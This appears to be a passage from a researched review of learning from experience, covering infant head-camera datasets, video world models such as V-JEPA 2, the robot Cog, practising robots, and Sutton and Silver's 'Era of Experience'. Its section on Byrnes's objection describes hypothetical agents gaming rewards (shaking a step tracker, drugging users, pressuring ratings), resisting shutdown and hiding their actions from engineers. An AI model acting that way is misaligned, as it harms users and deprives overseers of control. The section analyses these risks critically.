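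Time order hurt word learning badly but ZWM hardly at all, probably because almost any few minutes of video show objects moving and the camera turning, so ZWM trains on the same skill every day. Words recur less regularly. A family may talk about a paddling pool for two months and then not mention it again until the next summer, by which time the network has changed its weights to suit other words. If this is right, how much a learner forgets depends heavily on how often its experience repeats what it has learned.

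### Where the same recordings yield little

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two standard kinds of vision-language model on BabyView. CLIP+ matches pictures with text, as CVCL does, and LLaVA learns to produce a caption. Their benchmark has over 3,700 questions about nouns, adjectives and grammar, using words from each model's training data. CLIP+ scored 53.6% and LLaVA 50.5%, where chance is 50%.

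The same models scored much higher, at 66.5% and 61.9%, when they learned from a similar quantity of captioned photographs. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the words fit the pictures. They used an existing model to compare each utterance with the frame from the same moment and with a random frame. On their scale, 0 means an utterance fits its own frame no better than a random one, and 1 is the maximum. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and BabyView 0.012.

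To test this explanation, they shuffled some of the photograph captions. CLIP+ still scored 61.2% when they reassigned three-quarters of the captions, and fell to chance only when they reassigned all of them. The fit between words and pictures clearly matters, but the model could learn even when many captions were mismatched. The fit in BabyView may be even worse than in the 75% mixture. Its blurred and repetitive pictures may also be part of the problem, but the shuffling experiment didn't test that.

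These scores don't contradict CVCL's, because the two tests measure different things. CVCL had to recognise common objects in one child's home, in frames from the same camera. The *EgoBabyVLM* questions include rare words and grammatical constructions, and they use cartoons as well as realistic pictures. A two-year-old who knows the family cat can usually recognise a cat in a picture book, but CVCL's score of 61.6% doesn't show that the network could do this reliably.

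Lin and colleagues also found little sign that hearing and vision helped each other. A text network trained only on BabyView's transcripts scored 72.9% on tests of syntax, where chance is 50%. Further training with pictures lowered the score slightly, to 71.8%. Current methods do not automatically learn more from each sense when given several, though people often assume that they will.

*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a stronger result. The researchers adapted ten tasks from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of tests that American clinicians use with young children, and trained a model from scratch on SAYCam. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, on some counting and quantity tasks, but they had also trained it on thousands of examples of such tasks. They used other trained models to remove clips in which the speech didn't fit the picture, keeping 138 of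 the original 478 hours. This filter would help with the problem that Lin and colleagues describe, but it brings in knowledge from outside the child's recordings.

These networks also do poorly at physics. Su and colleagues used SAYCam to train V-JEPA, a network that predicts its own internal representation of the hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. They tested it on pairs of clips, one of which shows something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind another. A model that has learned basic physics should make larger prediction errors on the impossible clip. V-JEPA picked the correct clip 50% of the time, which is chance, compared with 96% for people.

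Much larger datasets did not help. V-JEPA 2, a general video model trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52%. Another version, trained on just 128 hours of how-to videos, scored 54%. The problem seems to be with these methods or with learning physics from video alone, rather than with missing information in the children's recordings.

The work on ZWM suggests that the learning method is at least partly responsible. When Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView, it scored 37% on their test of what a hand does to objects, while ZWM scored 95% after training on the same recordings. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because V-JEPA 2 doesn't produce pictures. Still, one method's failure is weak evidence that the knowledge can't be learned from the recordings.

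### What a baby may start with

Another explanation for the weak results is that babies are born with some knowledge. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, has long argued that infants have *core knowledge*, a small set of innate ideas about things such as objects. Her strongest evidence is how early this knowledge appears. In experiments, infants tend to look longer at events that should be impossible, and in 1985 Spelke and two colleagues reported signs that five-month-olds expect hidden objects to keep existing.

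Head-camera studies can't refute this directly, because their recordings start too late. Children in BabyView are about five months old when recording begins, those in SAYCam are six months old, and the single child in the ZWM study was nine months old. But these studies can show whether a learner without innate ideas about objects could acquire them from ordinary video. If it could, infants' early knowledge would be weaker evidence for innateness.

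Aw and colleagues think their results challenge strong versions of Spelke's view. They distinguish innate machinery for learning from innate content. ZWM's network learns all its weights from video, but its design, its training method and the short routines used to query it are built in. Aw and colleagues call this a form of "architectural nativism".

The routines contain more human knowledge than this label suggests, though. The one that finds objects nudges a patch of the picture and marks whatever moves with it. This works because its designers already had a good definition of an object as something whose parts move together, which is close to one of the principles that Spelke considers innate. The network learned which parts of a picture belong together, but people decided that this was a useful question to ask.

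The design of the training task also mattered. When Aw and colleagues hid 90% of both frames instead of showing the first one in full, the smaller version of ZWM fell from 94% to 72% on the depth test, even though the recordings and network size were the same. This supports Brooks's reply to Sutton.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to encode compact rules for building them, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck. Zador used the argument to defend a large role for innate structure in animals. Aw and colleagues use it to argue that routines as short as theirs could be encoded in the genome. The size limit is compatible with either view, since a short rule can have large effects on what an animal does without learning. It mainly counts against an innate store of millions of facts, like Cyc's.

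Aw and colleagues also try to reconcile their design with Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. They say that built-in structure is right when data are limited, and that evolution could have found the structure by search, one of Sutton's two general methods. This is a reasonable account of babies, but for an AI system, somebody still has to write the routines. Aw and colleagues leave the possibility of learning them to future work.

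The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that the successes and failures of neural networks point to the importance of innate linguistic priors. According to Jiang and colleagues, he also argued that CVCL's hundreds of shuffled passes through its training data undermine any conclusion about how children learn. BabyCL was partly a reply to him. It shows that a network can learn some words from recordings in their natural order, but it uses large buffers and scores lower, so part of his objection remains.

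The evidence on grammar is mixed. CLIP+ scored only 53.8% on the grammar questions in *EgoBabyVLM*, which Bowers could cite in his favour, but those questions require matching sentences with pictures. The text network, trained on transcripts of the same recordings, scored 72.9% on syntax tests, so ordinary speech around children contains information about grammar that even a network with no grammar built in can use.

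### What passive video leaves out

All of these networks learn only by observation, so they can't influence what the camera records. The child wearing it could, and the child's choices affect what the networks can learn. When a toddler picks up a toy and holds it close, the toy fills the picture, which makes it easier to learn about. A network gets some benefit from that choice, but it can't direct the camera toward something it has predicted badly. The child may have been looking at something the network has already learned.

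Action also helps to separate causes from coincidences. A child who pushes a box feels the push, sees the box move and can try again with a different box. Aw and colleagues describe ZWM's imagined nudges as stand-ins for actions, but the network never carries out a nudge to check its prediction. Su and colleagues suspect that feedback from action may be part of what their video model lacks, because children can compare their own movements with the changes in what they see.

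A person uses the inner ear and the brain's commands to the muscles to tell whether the head is moving. ZWM lacks these signals, so it has to be shown fixed corners before it can treat the camera as still. BabyView's motion sensors could supply some of this information, and Su and colleagues propose training on such data.

Touch is harder to replace, though vision can sometimes provide some of the same information. Aw and colleagues gave ZWM twelve scenes with a heavy and a light object, such as a dumbbell and a foam cube. When they moved the light object into the heavy one, the network predicted that the heavy one would stay still, but when they moved the heavy object, it predicted that the light one would be pushed along. They call the test preliminary, and it has no numerical score. Still, it suggests that a network can learn from video alone that some familiar things are hard to move.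 It is less clear what the network would predict for a box that might be full or empty, whereas a child can pick up the box to find out.

Social cues are missing as well. Lin and colleagues point out that gaze and pointing help children work out what somebody is talking about, and that speech often refers to past or upcoming events. The two models they trained match words mainly with what is in view at the same time. Some of this information is in the recordings, since a parent's pointing hand is often visible, and a better method might use it. But a parent also adjusts to the child, by naming the toy the child has just reached for or correcting a wrong word. The camera records those replies to S, A and Y, but a network gets no reply when it says "dog" to a picture of a cat.

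## Robots and video models: learning from bodies and cameras

A robot can move, see what happens and try something else, which a network trained on head-camera recordings can't do. Rodney Brooks argued in the mid-1980s, soon after Lenat's team began work on Cyc, that intelligence depends on this kind of contact with the world. In 1993 his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started building Cog, a humanoid robot that they hoped would develop much as an infant does.

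### Brooks and the robot Cog

Brooks set out the argument in "Intelligence without Representation", which he circulated in 1986 and published in 1991. A typical robot of the time built an internal description of the room, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Brooks considered the description the weak point, because it took a long time to compute and went out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. A robot with working sensors could look again instead. He also noted that animals had moved around and found food for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could reason in words, and he took this as a sign that sensing and moving are the hard part.

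Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviour and no central plan. Jackson's *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human* describes how one layer steered toward a target while a lower one avoided obstacles and took priority whenever something was in the way. Brooks took ten years to build a robot based on an insect. He had meant to continue with a reptile and then a small mammal, but he went straight to a human being because "I saw my own mortality getting in the way".

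Cog was a human figure from the waist up, with 21 independently movable joints, cameras, microphones, and sensors for balance and limb position. According to MIT News' *Team building humanoid robot*, Brooks's ultimate goal was to build a robot like Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, though he admitted that this probably wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

*Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) describes a plan for the robot Cog to learn easy skills first and use them to learn harder ones, with people helping it as a parent helps a baby. Cog first learned which eye movement would bring an object to the centre of its view. It then reused that map to learn which arm movement would point at the object, which made the second task much simpler. It also used vision to learn to locate sounds. When something moved and made a noise, Cog used the position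 it saw to learn where the sound had come from.

In some cases the behavior came mostly from the physics of the robot's body. A separate oscillator drove each joint of Cog's arms and adjusted its rhythm to what it sensed at that joint. Nothing connected the two arms, and they moved without coordination until somebody put a slinky between them. The pull of the spring then synchronized them, and Cog could play with the toy without any model of the slinky or of its own arms.

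By 1998 Cog and its companion robot heads could also find faces, look at people's eyes and copy a nod. But the paper ends by listing problems the group had not solved, including how a robot could use its skills in new situations and how a collection of parts with conflicting goals could act coherently. In about 2005, Brooks said in The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* that robots had become good at navigation but that "none of them really understands the objects they encounter outside of the lab".

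Cog most likely stopped short because it had no general way to learn. Its designers wrote a separate learning procedure for each skill, chose which senses to connect, and took the order of the skills from child psychology. Cog learned only the details, such as how far to move an eye. People had to supply each piece of knowledge at Cycorp and each part of the learning system at MIT, so human labor limited both projects, and neither system took over its own development.

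This makes Cog poor evidence against the second claim for experience, that a sensory and interactive stream contains the knowledge needed for general competence. Even if the stream does contain that knowledge, the small learning programs of the 1990s could not have extracted most of it. Cog does show that a body, several senses and patient teachers are not enough without a powerful learning method.

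Brian Scassellati, who worked on Cog, wrote in *MIT Cog* (2017) that the project's largest effect was probably to revive interest in social skills, which led to the field of social robotics. Brooks wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018) that his earlier layered designs had led to more than 20 million robots in people's homes. Those robots clean floors, so their commercial success is little evidence of general competence.

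### How much does a four-year-old see?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the case for sensory learning as a sum. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second:

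$$16{,}000\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600\ \tfrac{\text{seconds}}{\text{hour}} \times 10^{6}\ \tfrac{\text{bytes}}{\text{second}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

LeCun rounds this up to $10^{14}$, which is also his figure for the training text of a large language model. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take about 400,000 years to read that text. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

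LeCun's 2024 version of this calculation favoured the child by much more. He assumed 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerve and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, which gave the child some fifty times as much data as the model. A recent version, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, keeps the $10^{14}$ bytes of text and the 400,000 years. With the lower rate for the optic nerve, the child and the model come out about level, so the headline is hard to justify. The argument still supports the claim that a child gets about as much data in four years as a model gets from nearly everything people have put online.

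Even one megabyte per second is toward the high end of estimates for the optic nerve, which range from about 1 to 10 megabits per second, or roughly 0.1 to 1.3 megabytes. At those rates, the child would receive between $7 \times 10^{12}$ and $7 \times 10^{13}$ bytes.

A more serious objection is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. A child who spends an hour looking at a bedroom ceiling takes in 3.6 gigabytes by LeCun's method, as much as the text of several thousand novels. Most of what anyone sees is nearly the same as what they saw a moment earlier. Text is redundant too, but much less so. LeCun answers that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, since a network can predict the hidden part of a video only if it is related to the visible part. That's true, and it explains why networks can learn from video, but it doesn't show how much useful knowledge each gigabyte contains.

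Blind children are also a problem for the argument. A commenter on the online essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, and should also count the pictures that current models train on. A child blind from birth receives almost none of LeCun's $10^{14}$ bytes and still becomes generally competent, as Turing's example of Helen Keller suggests. Such children do touch things, move around and talk to people, so they are evidence that vision isn't essential, but they don't show that a system could do without any senses.

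### V-JEPA 2: predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun argues that networks haven't learned more from video because they have been trained to predict every pixel. When a camera pans across a room, for example, nobody could predict exactly what will come into view, so the network produces a blurry average of the possibilities. In his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network predicts an abstract description of the missing part. The description can include the path of a thrown ball and leave out the position of each blade of grass behind it.

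The main test of this idea is a system from Meta, LeCun's employer at the time. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it to reduce this loss:

$$\big\lVert\, P_\phi\big(\Delta_y,\, E_\theta(x)\big) - \text{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \,\big\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is a short video clip and $x$ is the same clip with some patches missing. The encoder $E_\theta$ turns video into lists of numbers, called features. The predictor $P_\phi$ takes the features of the visible patches, and markers $\Delta_y$ showing where the gaps are, and predicts the features of the missing patches. The double bars denote the sum of the sizes of the errors.

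The encoder could make this loss zero by giving every video the same features, but the network would then have learned nothing. To prevent this, the method takes its targets from a second encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, whose weights are a running average of the first one's. The "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training can't reduce the error by changing the targets directly.

V-JEPA 2's training data included more than a million hours of internet video, over sixty times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. It still scored barely above chance on Su and colleagues' test of impossible events, which suggests that the volume of data is not the main factor in learning about objects.

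Increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million clips raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one point. In another experiment, filtering a large set of YouTube videos raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. The filter selected scenes similar to those in several datasets researchers had already assembled, so human judgement about which videos to use helped at least as much as a roughly tenfold increase in their number.

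### From watching to acting

Internet video doesn't include motor commands, so the first stage of training can't teach a robot what its own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and used just under 62 hours of robot arm recordings to train a new predictor. It learned to predict the features of the next frame from the frames so far, the position of the robot's hand, and the hand's next movement. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

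The robot then used this world model to plan. A person gave it a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in the gripper, and the system chose movements to minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \big\lVert\, P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \,\big\rVert_1$$

where $\hat a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ imagined movements, $s_k$ is the current position of the hand, $z_k$ is the current view as features, and $z_g$ is the goal picture as features. In the robot tests, $T$ was 1, so the system looked only one movement ahead:

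1. It generated 800 random movements and predicted the view after each.
2. It kept the movements whose predicted views were closest to the goal, and generated 800 more that were similar to them.
3. After ten rounds it carried out the best movement, up to 13 centimetres long.
4. It took a new picture and started again.

The robot took 16 seconds to choose each movement. Picking up an object and putting it somewhere else took 18 movements, so it needed almost five minutes of computing for a job that a person does in a couple of seconds.

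Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations. Octo had already trained on over a million recorded robot movements, and they trained it further on the full collection from which they had drawn their own system's 62 hours.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
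| Moving the empty hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasping a box | 0% | 25% |
| Moving a cup that it is already holding | 15% | 75% |
| Moving a box that it is already holding | 70% | 75% |
| Picking up a cup and putting it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Picking up a box and putting it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

These percentages are rough because each comes from only 20 attempts. A score of 65% is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Oddly, the robot did better at picking up and moving a box than at just grasping one, even though the first task includes the second. For the longer task, though, it was given two pictures of intermediate stages as extra help. Still, on most of the tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC's lead over Octo is too large to be chance.

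This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn something useful for action mostly by watching. The encoder and the robot's predictor were trained without text, which is unusual for a recent robot model. But the robot did not practice on its own. People steered the arm in the 62 hours of recordings, though Assran and colleagues did not tell the network which attempts had succeeded. People also filmed the videos, supplied the goal pictures and tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. By Sutton's strict definition, none of the training data was the system's own experience.

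The longer jobs needed intermediate pictures because planning far ahead was too hard. Small prediction errors add up, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A robot clearing a table can't depend on someone to photograph each stage in advance.

### Does it help to ignore the pixels?

*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. Other researchers think generating the whole picture is better. In *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind argues that networks take whatever shortcut a task allows. A network that only labels pictures of cows can succeed by detecting grass, but one that draws the scene must also get the cow, the light and the shadows right, so it has to learn more. His main evidence is Veo 3, Google's video model, which can outline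 objects and solve some mazes although nobody trained it to.

Experiments so far support both sides. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, which they trained further on robot recordings. It took four minutes to choose each movement, even though it considered only a tenth as many options as V-JEPA 2, and it never managed to pick up and move an object. However, the Zero-shot World Model trained on BabyView predicts pixels, and it did far better than V-JEPA 2 on the test of what a moving hand does to objects. It avoids much of the blur because it sees a few patches of the next frame. Discarding detail clearly reduces the computation needed for planning, but it is less clear that it helps a network learn how objects behave.

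Meta continued the series in March 2026 with V-JEPA 2.1, which trains the features to describe each part of a picture more precisely. Its developers report that success at grasping with a real robot rose by 20 percentage points. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to build world models, which The Next Web describes as a billion-dollar bet. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that such models will have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, which developers of language models tend to neglect.

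Yuki Asano, another contributor to *Visual General Intelligence*, thinks that a larger video model of either kind would not solve the main problem. Current models learn from clips that people have collected, cut up and shuffled, and then they stop learning. He wants a system that learns from a single continuous stream, detects when something is new, and selects which parts of itself to change. Language would come later, as a way to communicate with it. This is close to what Brooks wanted from Cog, but Asano expects neural networks to learn most of what Brooks's group had to design.

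### Robots that improve by practising

Dupoux and colleagues point out that infants roll and crawl first, then learn to walk by trial and error, rather than starting by imitating how adults move. The number of possible movements is enormous, and the researchers discuss the idea that a baby's body makes the search easier, because its eyes see little detail at first and its muscles tend to move in groups. Brooks's group made the same suggestion in 1998.

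Robots have learned best from practice that a computer can simulate. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking anything, and Dupoux and colleagues cite humanoid robots that learned to walk in simulation and then walked over difficult ground outdoors. This is much like learning Go, which a computer can also simulate. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on details such as how cloth folds or how a particular lid sticks, so robots have to do more of that practice in the real world.

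The best-known recent example is $\pi^*_{0.6}$, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025. It is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The robot improves at a task as follows:

1. The network learns the task from demonstrations, in which people steer the robot by remote control.
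2. The robot tries the task by itself. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to get the robot out of trouble.
3. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is done.
4. The program uses these estimates to judge whether each movement helped.
5. The first network trains on good and bad movements together, each with a label that says which it is. When the robot goes back to work, the program asks for good ones.

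The judgement in the fourth step is the *advantage*. In simplified form, with a cost of 1 for every step:

$$A_t = V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t) - N$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $V$ is minus the estimated number of steps remaining. Suppose the estimate is 60 steps when a robot starts to unfold a shirt, and falls to 40 after 10 steps of work. Then $A_t = -40 + 60 - 10 = 10$, so the movement saved about ten steps compared with the second network's estimate. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the estimate had risen to 70, the advantage would have been −20.

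Like AlphaGo Zero's search, this method gets more information out of a single result. A person judges each attempt once, though it may last several minutes, and the second network turns that judgement into a rating for each movement. But a robot folding laundry has no exact rules to search with, so it has to learn from earlier attempts how well the current one is going.

Physical Intelligence reported that practice more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The clearest test of practice alone was folding a T-shirt so that the collar always faced up. After two rounds of practice without human corrections, the robot got this right 97% of the time.

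Most of the robot's knowledge still came from sources other than practice. The network began as Gemma 3, a Google model that had learned from text and images on the web, which is presumably why it could already connect the word "cup" with a cup. It then learned to move from demonstrations. Practice made it faster and more reliable at tasks that people had already shown it, and people chose those tasks and judged whether it had succeeded. The result supports the third claim for experience, that general learning methods can extract knowledge with a feasible amount of resources, but only for the last stage of learning a skill. It doesn't show that a robot could reach that stage by practice alone.

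### More demonstrations

Generalist, another American robotics company, has put more effort into collecting recordings than into letting robots practise. In the same month, it announced its model GEN-0, which it said was trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling real objects. It said the collection was growing by 10,000 hours a week. The 270,000 hours are more than 4,000 times the robot data that V-JEPA 2-AC used, and about 17 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake.

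Generalist reported that the model's errors fell along a power law as the data grew:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting the next movement in a recording, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the task. A curve like this lets a company predict how far the error will fall with more data, as developers of language models have done for years. Each improvement also takes more data than the one before. If doubling the data cut the error by 5%, halving the error would take between 13 and 14 doublings, or roughly 10,000 times as much data.

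The company also found that its models with about a billion weights stopped benefiting from new data, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. Small size may be part of the reason Cog's learning programs never combined into anything larger, though their designers also had very little data to give them.

GEN-0's results are evidence for learning over hand-written rules, since nobody wrote rules for handling a screwdriver. They are weaker evidence for learning from a system's own experience, because people chose the actions in most of the recordings. The error measures how closely the model's predictions match a recording, so a robot whose model has a low error can still drop the screwdriver.

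Physical Intelligence and Generalist reported their own results and chose which tasks to show. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a Stanford-led competition, provided an outside test with 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation and 10,000 demonstrations, 200 for each task. The winning team adapted $\pi_{0.5}$, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. Even with web pretraining and the demonstrations, the adapted model left most of the work unfinished, scoring 26% on a scale that gives partial credit for incomplete tasks. Newer systems may do a good deal better, since the test is from late 2025 and the winning model had not practised in the way that $\pi^*_{0.6}$ does.

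## Sutton and Silver's programme: agents that never stop learning

Physical Intelligence's robots learn in rounds, and their weights stay fixed in between. Richard Sutton and David Silver, a leader of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, want an agent that learns for as long as it runs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that such agents will surpass people in many fields.

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three periods. In the first, programs such as AlphaZero learned by trial and error in simulators, but their methods did not extend to open-ended problems. In the second, language models gained breadth by learning from human text, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. The third, an era of experience, would combine that breadth with the ability to discover. They see an early sign of it in AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and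 produced 100 million more through practice.

### What would have to change

An agent of this kind has one stream of experience that lasts for months or years. A chatbot usually retains little from one conversation to the next, but a health assistant connected to someone's watch could detect in March that its advice in January hadn't worked. The agent also acts on the world directly, for instance by running code, pointing a telescope or controlling a robot arm in a laboratory.

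The agent's rewards come from the measured consequences of its actions. Suppose an assistant invents a cake recipe. An expert can read the recipe and grade it, or somebody can bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. An assistant rewarded only by the expert's grade can't learn to make a good cake whose recipe experts would dismiss. People take part in both cases, and Silver and Sutton count the eater's report as experience. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience.

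Finally, the agent plans by predicting what its own actions will cause. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would use a world model to predict how each might affect the user's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton think agents that only imitate human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. An agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and only interacting with the world could have corrected it.

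The cake example is a good argument for measuring outcomes, but it is an easy case because a cake takes about an hour to test, while a diet can take years. How much an agent can learn this way will vary a lot between fields.

### A fitness goal with two levels of reward

Users want different things at different times, so an agent that always maximises one measured quantity would make a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network compute the reward from the agent's dealings with both the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. They don't specify the function, but the simplest version is a weighted sum:

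$$r = w_h h + w_s s + w_n n$$

Here $h$, $s$ and $n$ are scores for heart rate, sleep and number of steps, where 0 is the user's normal day and a positive number is an improvement. The agent learns at the lower level what advice brings a high $r$, while the system adjusts the weights $w$ at the upper level to make the user more satisfied.

Suppose the weights start at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which makes steps the most important. The agent learns to suggest long walks late at night, and the user complains of being tired. The system then changes the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

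| Day | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward before the complaint | Reward after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walk at night | 0 | −1 | +2 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Short walk, early to bed | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The better day now earns more reward. The user had to complain only once, while the agent can learn from measurements every day, so a little human feedback directs a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton hope the same mechanism would stop an agent that was making far too many paperclips, because its reward would change when people showed concern. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment between the agent's goals and what people intended. They also expect people to have fewer chances to step in when an agent pursues long-term goals by itself.

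### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that powerful AI will probably come from such agents. But he thinks this reward scheme would make them dangerous.

His first worry is *specification gaming*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. It could improve the sleep score by drugging the user, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off.

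User feedback is supposed to catch such behaviour. Byrnes pictures the upper level choosing among reward functions with a hundred adjustable weights, which he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every choice gives a very capable agent a reason to do something terrible, choosing cleverly doesn't help. In the fitness example, the user's complaint removes the reason for night walks but makes drugging the user more rewarding. If the feedback itself is the reward, the agent can gain by pressuring the user into giving a good rating.

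Byrnes also worries about *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent judges its plans by a learned estimate of future reward, and that estimate may be wrong in situations new to the agent. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug that their brains would find rewarding, because their learned estimate of its value is low. We approve of that choice, but a programmer who relied on reward to control an agent would have a problem if the agent avoided rewarding actions in the same way.

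Engineers currently deal with both problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the shutdown and hide what it is doing.

In comments on the essay, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway to reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes replied that he expects ordinary debugging to keep working for current systems, which would let companies build more capable agents without solving the underlying problem. Sutton answered Byrnes on X. His general view, reported from a September 2025 speech in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), is that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that some people and organisations benefit from stoking it. Even if that's true, it doesn't help anyone write a safe reward function. Silver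 has been more cautious. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he said that the idea needed an enormous amount of research and that "we're not there yet".

The two-level scheme can correct mistakes that users notice and are still able to report, which probably covers most of what goes wrong with weak agents. It offers no way to correct an agent that can interfere with those reports. Byrnes gives examples but no proof for the claim that every reward function in the pit is dangerous. His objection also assumes that learning from experience can produce great competence, so people who doubt that can't use it as support.

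### The big world argument

Sutton's main reason for the fourth claim, that learning must continue, is the Big World Hypothesis. His former student Khurram Javed wrote it up as a paper, and the two explain it in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview. The world contains many other agents, each with its own mind, so no agent can store an accurate model of it. The agent has to use a rough approximation, which works best if it suits the part of the world the agent is in. When the agent moves on, or that part changes, the approximation needs to change too.

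Similarly, a taxi driver's knowledge of shortcuts is excellent in one city but nearly useless in another, and few drivers could learn every city in advance.

The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train their systems mainly in simulation. Javed asked in reply how many engineers built the simulator. When a car behaves differently on the road than in simulation, those engineers find and correct the error. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator, a world model, and correct it from experience. His argument for taking humans out of this process relies on the same kind of hidden human work that Brooks had cited in defence of built-in knowledge.

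The argument gives good reason to think that any fixed system will be missing something, but less reason to think that the network's weights must change during use. A program with fixed weights can look up facts or keep notes, much as a driver in a strange city can consult a map. A footnote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* allows an agent to adapt by any means, including in-context learning. Sutton was stricter in the interview. When the host mentioned assistants that remember things about their users, he objected that "their weights never change".

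Sutton is less strict about starting from nothing. He says prior knowledge and learning should work together, and he expects people to copy trained robots and let the copies keep learning. Most robots would then start with a great deal of knowledge, though it would come from another robot's experience.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

If weights do have to keep changing, a network trained by ordinary deep learning can lose its ability to learn new tasks, even if it doesn't need to remember old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this loss of plasticity in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a network to tell apart two categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Then they gave it another pair, and continued for thousands of pairs. They always tested the network on new pictures from the current pair, so forgetting earlier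 pairs couldn't lower the score.

With one typical setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The later pairs were no harder on average, so the network itself must have become worse at learning.

A new network starts with small, varied random weights, which give it many different features to build on. Long training uses up this variety. Some units stop responding to almost any input, others come to duplicate each other, and the weights grow large, which makes them slower to change. *Continual backpropagation*, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed, keeps adding variety. It gives each unit a score $u$ for how much the rest of the network uses it:

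$$u \leftarrow \eta\, u + (1-\eta)\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's current output, the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections, and $\eta$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes $u$ a running average. The program then does the following:

1. It trains the network as usual and updates every score.
2. Now and then, it picks a unit with one of the lowest scores and gives it new random incoming weights.
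3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, since its score also starts at zero.

Replacements are rare. At a rate of one in 100,000 per unit per update, a layer of 512 units would replace one about every 195 updates. This was enough to keep the network learning well throughout 5,000 pairs. The method also helped a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep walking as the ground's friction changed, a task on which a standard reinforcement learning method eventually failed.

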